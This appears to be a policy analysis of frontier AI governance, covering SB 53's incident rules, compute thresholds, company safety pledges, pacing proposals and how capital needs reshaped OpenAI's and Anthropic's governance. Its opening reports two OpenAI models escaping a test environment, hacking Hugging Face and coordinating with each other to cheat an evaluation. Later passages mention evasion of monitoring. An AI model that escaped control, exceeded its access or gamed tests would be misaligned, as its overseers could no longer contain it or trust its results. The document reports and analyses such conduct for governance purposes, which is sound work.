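In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

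OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards reduced to measure the models' full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that they were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had coordinated with each other through message boards without human involvement.

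OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered the California law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

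That threshold is the definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of one, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
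- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The loss-of-control clause describes the incident best, but it requires an injury, and there is no sign that the hack hurt anyone. Nothing OpenAI disclosed suggests damage near $1 billion either. The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it is debatable whether it applied. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to escape, so the exception for evaluations might not cover what the models did. Even then, the state would have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

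The incident therefore seems to have fallen outside the law mainly because of the injury requirement, and possibly also because of the exception for evaluations. This is an inference from the statute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the state's November report on AI safety, recommends wider incident reporting but doesn't name the clause that excluded the hack.

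The compute threshold doesn't seem to have made any difference, because the loss-of-control clause would still have required an injury if the threshold had been 10^25. Getting a law's scope right only helps if its duties apply to the events that matter, and in Shift more of those events are likely to happen inside companies, before any release. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them, along with incident reports, from public records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

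Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. He has a point about reporting. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm never happened.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once lobbied against, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. In September, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, including a way to shut down dangerous models, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order led to the November report, which also recommends that the state set baseline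 standards for all AI companies. If lawmakers took "all" literally, those standards would have no size threshold, and even the smallest developers would have to pay for compliance.

### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

A dispute about federal AI law centres on the cost to small developers. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation, and critics focused on a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that large companies could absorb the costs of the rules more easily than small firms and independent developers could.

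Sacks is right that compliance has fixed costs. OpenAI said that the stronger security it added after the summer's incidents took substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power, and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, suggested that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs, so OpenAI's request for stricter rules could also protect its lead.

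But few small firms train models near 10^25 FLOP. At late-November compute rental prices, a final run of that size costs about $20 million, and a developer that has to do its own research would spend perhaps $80 million to $200 million on R&D computing. A firm that fine-tunes another company's large model would also be exempt if a federal law copied SB 53's definition, which counts a company as a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold. The 100-fold gap is also misleading because it compares the cutoff with runs of about 10^27 FLOP, while most of Anthropic's models this year took less than 10^26.

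Sacks's objection will get stronger as computing gets cheaper. In Trend, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million by the end of 2028, and in a glut with H100s at $1 an hour it would cost $7 million. Limiting the expensive duties to developers above a set level of revenue or spending would address most of the objection. Smaller developers above the compute threshold could then only need to notify the regulator and run a standard capability test.

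The drift figures are a good argument for lowering the threshold to 10^25. At sixfold progress a year, a threshold of 10^25 today covers about the same abilities as SB 53's threshold did when Newsom signed it, so the change would restore the law's original reach. Developers who sell in the EU also already have to deal with a threshold at that level. But the gap would be just as wide again after about 15 months, or after seven months in Collapse.

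In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. The risk from an AI system depends partly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, neither of which training FLOP measures. They also think that rules based on a model's characteristics quickly go out of date and would be hard to update, even for a regulator with the power to do so.

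A company-based law would immediately cover Anthropic's smaller models without anybody having to estimate their size. It also fits the Hugging Face incident, in which the danger came from how a company ran its tests. It would miss small newcomers, however, and how much that matters depends on which planning case comes true. In Shift, nearly all the dangerous work happens at a few rich companies, so the law does very well. In Collapse, it would regulate the companies that are easiest to find while many others reached the same abilities.

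### SB 53's yearly review

California's legislature expected the definitions in SB 53 to go out of date, so it required the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53, so a federal threshold of 10^25 operations would probably lead it to recommend the same threshold for California.

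The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in a report to the legislature. This is a weakness because the definitions stay the same until legislators pass a new law. A stronger version of the bill from July 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September, the bill only let the department offer the legislature guidance, according to a later Assembly analysis.

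The review is also slow. For the first report, the department considers only public comments it received before June 2026. That cutoff came before the Hugging Face incident and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its models. If the report arrives in January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that autumn, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. In those 19 months, the computation needed for a fixed ability would fall about 6-fold at the slowest of the three rates of progress, 17-fold at the central rate and 650-fold at the fastest. Legislators need a two-thirds vote to make a law take effect immediately.

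One reason to let elected legislators set the thresholds is that changing them changes who has to obey the law, and companies need to know that in advance. Another is that an agency under political pressure could raise a threshold until it covered nobody, or lower it until it covered university labs. Under California's SB 1047, a state agency would have set the computation threshold from 2027 on, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. This would have protected small developers from an overeager agency, but it would also have kept the agency from covering any model whose training cost had fallen below $100 million.

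A better compromise is to let an agency change the threshold within limits that the legislature sets in advance, such as 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Each change would take effect unless legislators rejected it within a few months. Similarly, the European Commission can already amend the threshold in the EU's AI Act to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object. The Act has no formula for when to do this, though, and the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when Ansari reviewed it in April 2026.

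## Writing company safety commitments that hold when costs change

A legislature can need more than a year to change a threshold, but a company can rewrite its own safety rules whenever it likes. Voluntary commitments are therefore easy to keep up to date and just as easy to weaken. How well one survives a change in costs depends mostly on four choices in its wording:

- The unit. A company can promise a fixed amount of computing, a share of its total, a ratio between two kinds of spending, or action once a model reaches a given capability.
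- The condition. The promise can hold always, or only if something else is true, such as competitors doing the same.
- The measurer. The company can check itself or let an outsider do it.
- The power to change the promise. Executives, a board or an outside body can hold it, with or without a notice period.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This was a fixed amount, though it is easy to misread as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, and it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

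If a company's computing triples each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total shrinks to

share after t years = 20% ÷ 3^t

If a company's computing triples every year, a fifth of its original computing will be 6.7 percent of the total after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. Even if a safety team had a fifth of the original chips for all four years, it would get only 2 percent of the computing the company used in that time. OpenAI's spending on computing grew almost this fast. A fifth of what it spent in 2024 would be less than 3 percent of what it committed to spend in 2026.

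The team doesn't seem to have received even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. According to Fortune, nobody had settled how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant an equal amount every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Because the promise had no schedule and nobody outside OpenAI measured the allocation, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it until after the team was dissolved.

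A fixed amount of computing suits research on models of a fixed ability. If methods improve sixfold a year, then after two years the same chips can train a model that would have needed 36 times as much computing at the start. But a team that has to study the company's newest models needs an allocation that grows with them.

A safety commitment set as a share of total computing grows automatically, but it may grow larger than a safety team could use well. A fifth of OpenAI's 2026 commitment, for example, would be $10 billion a year, and a company is likely to abandon a promise that seems wasteful. The share also depends on how many customers the company serves, which has little to do with how much safety research it needs. A ratio of safety research to capability research avoids this dependence on customer numbers. Either version needs a minimum, because a company that cuts its computing by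 half would otherwise halve its safety research too.

### How Anthropic decided when to test its models

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

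A promise like that only works if the company notices when a model gets close to a new level. In the first version, Anthropic said it would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months in any case, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation needed to train a model if methods had not improved. A run with twice as many FLOP and methods three times as efficient counts as a sixfold increase. Anthropic planned to estimate it from results such as how well a model predicts test text.

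This unit adapts to changing costs much better than raw FLOP does, because the tests come sooner when methods improve faster. If growth in computation is multiplied by algorithmic progress in each planning case, effective compute at the frontier grows fourfold in:

| | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 20-fold | 12-fold | 200-fold | 6-fold |
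| Months until the next test | 5.5 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

However, effective compute can miss improvements that matter. In June 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for its predecessor Claude 3 Opus, but that the new model hadn't reached the fourfold trigger. A company can also miss a large increase if it compares each model only with the one before, because two threefold steps make a ninefold increase without triggering a test. It should instead compare each model with the last one it fully tested.

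In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed its teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous capability, because such specific numbers can go out of date. In Trend, a developer would use up a sixfold buffer in about seven months.

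The fourfold trigger disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In Trend, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold in six months, so growth over the longest gap between reports is close to the old trigger. In Collapse, it would grow 14-fold, and Anthropic would publish sooner only if it judged that a change was significant. The 2024 rule was safer in this respect because it applied whichever limit came first.

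Running costs affect when the most demanding recommendations in Anthropic's policy apply. These start once AI can automate AI research, and one test is whether Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that can do the work today at 50 times the cost would reach this threshold in 14 months if inference costs fell sevenfold a year, as in Trend. With the same abilities, it would take 25 months in Rise and seven in Collapse. A cost condition makes sense for predicting when a company will automate its research, but a company could still use an expensive model for the few tasks that matter most. The policy doesn't rely on cost alone, since a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also counts.

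Anthropic defines that as progress at twice the usual rate that is likely to keep accelerating and is plausibly caused in large part by automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR found in October that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. According to an AI-written summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

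### What companies promise if competitors don't follow

A safeguard that delays a model costs a company more when rivals don't delay theirs, and companies' safety policies take this into account. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In the 2026 version, whether Anthropic promises to delay at all depends on its competitors.

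Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their level of safety. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

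Neither promise to delay covers a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such a race, but it could go ahead. If it justified going ahead by arguing that its models added little to the risks others were already creating, it would have to publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, would also have to approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

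The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies safeguards by default, but lets OpenAI adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

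The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. The company recommends some measures for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. The framework doesn't list any steps the company must take before using this exception.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the company isn't bound to delay when the evidence is uncertain. Rivals keep their models and safeguards secret, so this uncertainty is normal. OpenAI's clause is better drafted on this point, although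 OpenAI itself judges whether its conditions are met.

Falling costs would weaken Anthropic's version further. Suppose each competitor with a highly capable model independently has a 90 percent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three competitors and 12 percent with 20. In the Collapse scenario, the second promise would rarely apply, and the first wouldn't either, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead. In the Rise scenario, there are fewer competitors and the promises are more likely to apply, but a developer short of money may find it hardest to delay.

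### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

In late 2026, executives and researchers started proposing ways to slow down, or "pace", the whole frontier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits on pretraining loss. The loss measures how badly a model that has finished pretraining predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.7 means 50 percent. Pachocki's figures are the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss.

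*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) supports this measure on the grounds that AI's varied abilities mostly come from one process, getting better at predicting text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss also remains informative after benchmarks stop being useful. Loss also suits an institution that has to survive changing costs, because it measures a result. If better methods let a developer reach a given loss with a tenth of the computation, a FLOP limit effectively becomes ten times looser, while a loss limit remains just as strict.

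Pachocki proposed "common limits" on loss and other measures. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He didn't name a level or a start date for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

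The date when a limit would start to matter depends heavily on the pace of research. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take four and a half years to get from 0.8 to 0.7 at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. OpenAI's newest models are already below 0.8. The sample of code is small, though, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's suggestion that the sudden bend in the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

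Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a loss of 0.8 per token, the second has a loss of about 0.62, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly agreed that an adjustment was possible.

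### Kaplan's objections and his alternative

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

The first problem is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 compared with 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later,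 so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from honest choices about training data. Davidmanheim replied to a similar criticism that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, which is a fair point for companies that aren't deliberately sabotaging their scores.

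The third objection is that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track three things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would cover most of what loss misses. But they are harder to turn into a single limit, because a developer could pass on one measure and fail on another, and capability scores depend on how much inference the tester pays for. A workable commitment would trigger the agreed response if a developer failed on any one of the four measures.

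Larsen and his co-authors raise a problem that better measures alone wouldn't solve. Researchers at a developer that has reached a limit can keep inventing better methods without using them in a large run. If the limit is then lifted, or somebody steals the methods, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and his co-authors still think a loss limit would do more good than harm if a competent third party enforced it, because the delay is useful. Pachocki's essay doesn't name such a party. Larsen also co-wrote a competing plan, which would limit the research itself.

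### Dean and Larsen's cap on capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, capability research, other research and idle time. It would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, capability research takes 66 percent of computing without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent.

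The starting figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that all research, including safety research, made up 60 percent of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing.

Whether the cap works depends on how capability research is defined. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. A broad definition closes loopholes, but it could discourage safety research that also makes AI more capable. Companies could still do research on uncounted computers or mislabel it. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand such evasion, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

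A bigger weakness is that limiting capability research to a fixed share of computing doesn't slow its long-run growth. Going from 66 to 20 percent cuts capability research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing triples every year, capability research returns to its old absolute amount in 13 months and then grows as fast as before, so the limit delays it by about a year. Slowing its long-run growth would require a permitted share that falls as total computing rises, or a cap on the absolute amount.

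The cap also affects companies unequally. A developer with many customers can earn money by moving chips from research to inference, while one that spends as little on inference as Z.ai did in early 2025 would have to rent out its chips or leave them idle.

### The commitments in the four planning cases

| Commitment | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of computing for safety | Falls from 20% to about 2% in two years | Keeps its share if the company stops growing | Loses share, but each chip does far more | Falls as in Trend |
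| Limit on pretraining loss | Binds within months at OpenAI's recent pace | Binds later if money runs short | Stays strict for signatories; newcomers pass it cheaply | Misses most of the progress |
| Kaplan's four measures | Work if companies agree on levels | Work, with few models to measure | Miss companies that haven't signed | Work well |
| Cap on the share of capability research | Buys about a year | Bites hardest when total computing shrinks | Weakens as research needs less computing | Covers the right activities, but buys only about a year |

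None of these commitments would work well in Collapse, because a promise binds only the companies that make it. If many others could train a model at the limit for tens of thousands of dollars, the signatories would soon be under pressure to stop holding back as everyone else caught up. Voluntary commitments are most useful in Rise and Shift, when a few large companies do most of the dangerous work. They should therefore include a date or a cost level at which the companies review whether a promise still makes sense.

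This shift also weakens promises about releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But Anthropic had three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, the last of them clearly more capable than its best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A pause on releases protects the public from misuse but still lets a company use its newest model to build the next one.

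### Conditional and unconditional promises

Critics argue that conditional promises are too easy to escape. Some competitor will nearly always have weaker safeguards, and the company that made the promise usually decides whether the condition is met. If every company's promise depends on the others, each can point to another and all can go ahead without breaking a promise. Sam Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc, but the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to do this.

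The argument for conditional commitments is that companies drop unconditional ones when keeping them gets expensive. Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. When the company gave it up, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argues that a careful developer that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. If a company states the limits of its promise, regulators at least know what they can't rely on.

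But this argument overlooks that outsiders benefit from seeing a company publicly abandon an unconditional promise. When Anthropic did so, Mowshowitz devoted a whole essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to whether the company had gone back on its word. Using an exception written in advance attracts much less attention. The original promise also had some effect before Anthropic dropped it, since other companies copied the framework and legislators in California, New York and the EU built on it.

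The disagreement is about whether a company that stops alone reduces the total risk. If it has a clear lead, it probably does, because nobody else can immediately do what it has declined to do. If five rivals are a month behind, a long pause achieves much less. Training costs largely determine which situation a company is in, so it's reasonable for the strength of a promise that could put it behind competitors to depend on those costs. That reasoning doesn't apply to promises to log computing use, test models and publish the results, which are worth doing whatever competitors do and don't make a company lose its position.

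A company should make its cheap safety promises unconditional and attach conditions only to expensive ones, such as delaying a model. The expensive promises should stay in force when the evidence about competitors is unclear. An outside body should confirm that a condition is met before the company is exempted from a promise, and the exemption should expire after perhaps six months unless the company shows that the condition is still met.

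At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some made the policy stricter, for example by letting the trustees ask for an outside review, and a company does need to be able to fix mistakes quickly. A simple rule would leave room for such changes and still give the public notice of weaker promises, by letting changes that strengthen a promise take effect immediately and delaying those that weaken one by 90 days.

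Under these rules, OpenAI could have written its 20 percent pledge differently. It could, for example, have promised safety researchers at least one chip-hour for every ten it used on capability research each quarter, and never less than three-quarters of what they got a year earlier. An outside auditor would have published the figure. In Trend and Shift, the allocation would have grown with the company's research, and in a bust it would have fallen gradually. The team's shortage of chips would also have become public within months, while the team's leaders were still there to use additional chips.

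## Protecting a developer's governance from its need for capital

A safety commitment lasts only as long as the people who control the company want to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave part of that control to people who don't share in the profits, OpenAI to a nonprofit and Anthropic to a trust. Both then needed far more money than their founders had planned for, and both rewrote their governance rules while raising it.

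### How a need for capital weakens control

Founders design a governance structure for the amount of capital they expect to need. If they need much more, they have to go back to investors, who can ask for different rules in return. The simplest effect is dilution:

investor's share = money invested ÷ value of the company after the investment

Suppose a nonprofit owns all of a developer worth $3 billion. It can raise $1 billion by selling 25 percent and keep a comfortable majority, but to raise $9 billion it has to sell 75 percent and lose its majority.

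Special voting shares can let a developer raise money without giving investors matching votes, but they don't remove the investors' bargaining power. If a developer can't train its next model without new money, investors can refuse to invest until the directors change the governance rules. The directors may honestly believe that rejecting these terms would destroy the company, and the mission with it. How much they concede depends on how many other investors are interested and how long the company's cash will last.

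A profit cap, which limits investors to a multiple of what they put in and gives the rest to a nonprofit, also weakens as the sums grow. Investors who put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times can take the first $100 billion of returns, while investors who put in $50 billion with a cap of 20 times can take the first $1 trillion. The second cap is five times stricter, yet the nonprofit gets nothing until returns are ten times as large. Investors may still find the second cap too strict, because someone who thinks the developer has a 1 in 20 chance of success, and expects to lose everything otherwise, would at best break even on average.

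### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Donors gave much less than they had pledged. In March 2024, after Musk sued, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

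According to the same account, OpenAI's leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. They discussed setting up a for-profit company and fought over who would control it. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In emails that later became court exhibits, his co-founders objected that this could give one person absolute control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Musk withheld funding during the talks and left the board in early 2018.

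OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company in March 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later ones. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. The nonprofit had given up a large part of the possible profits but kept almost all of its formal power.

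OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board still had the legal power to fire him, but it couldn't make the decision last because the company needed its employees' work and its investors' money.

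In December 2024, OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have held shares in the company but lost control of it. Some investors had strong influence over whether OpenAI restructured. Press reports said that SoftBank could cut its planned investment in the March 2025 funding round if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

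The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had power over OpenAI, because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the recapitalisation on those terms in October.

| Step | Profit caps | Nonprofit control |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2015) | None, because there were no investors | Complete |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | 100 times for the first investors | The nonprofit's board governs the company |
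| Proposal (December 2024) | Removed | Removed, in exchange for shares |
| Recapitalisation (October 2025) | Removed | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can replace them |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

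Ending the caps costs the nonprofit most if AI produces enormous wealth, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. Suppose the old caps let investors take the first $1 trillion. The nonprofit would get nothing up to that point and everything above it, while a 26 percent stake pays from the first dollar. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the stake is worth more than the old arrangement only if total returns stay below about $1.35 trillion.

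Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed its founding purpose, but the lawsuit didn't stop the recapitalisation. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case went on. The October agreement was still in place in June 2026, when a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, if the structure makes it hard for the company to go public at a reasonable valuation.

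### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic had OpenAI's example to learn from. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added a second safeguard, which it described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It owns a special class of stock whose only real use is to elect directors, and it now has the right to choose four of the company's seven directors.

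Anthropic's initial public offering closed on November 20, 2026. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), and seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the sales together raised about $117 billion after costs. Anthropic gave up roughly 8 or 9 percent of its shares but no control.

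Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a single new share, Class F, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share always carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, however much stock Anthropic issues. That vote elects the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent. Two suppliers, Amazon and Google, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares have no general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

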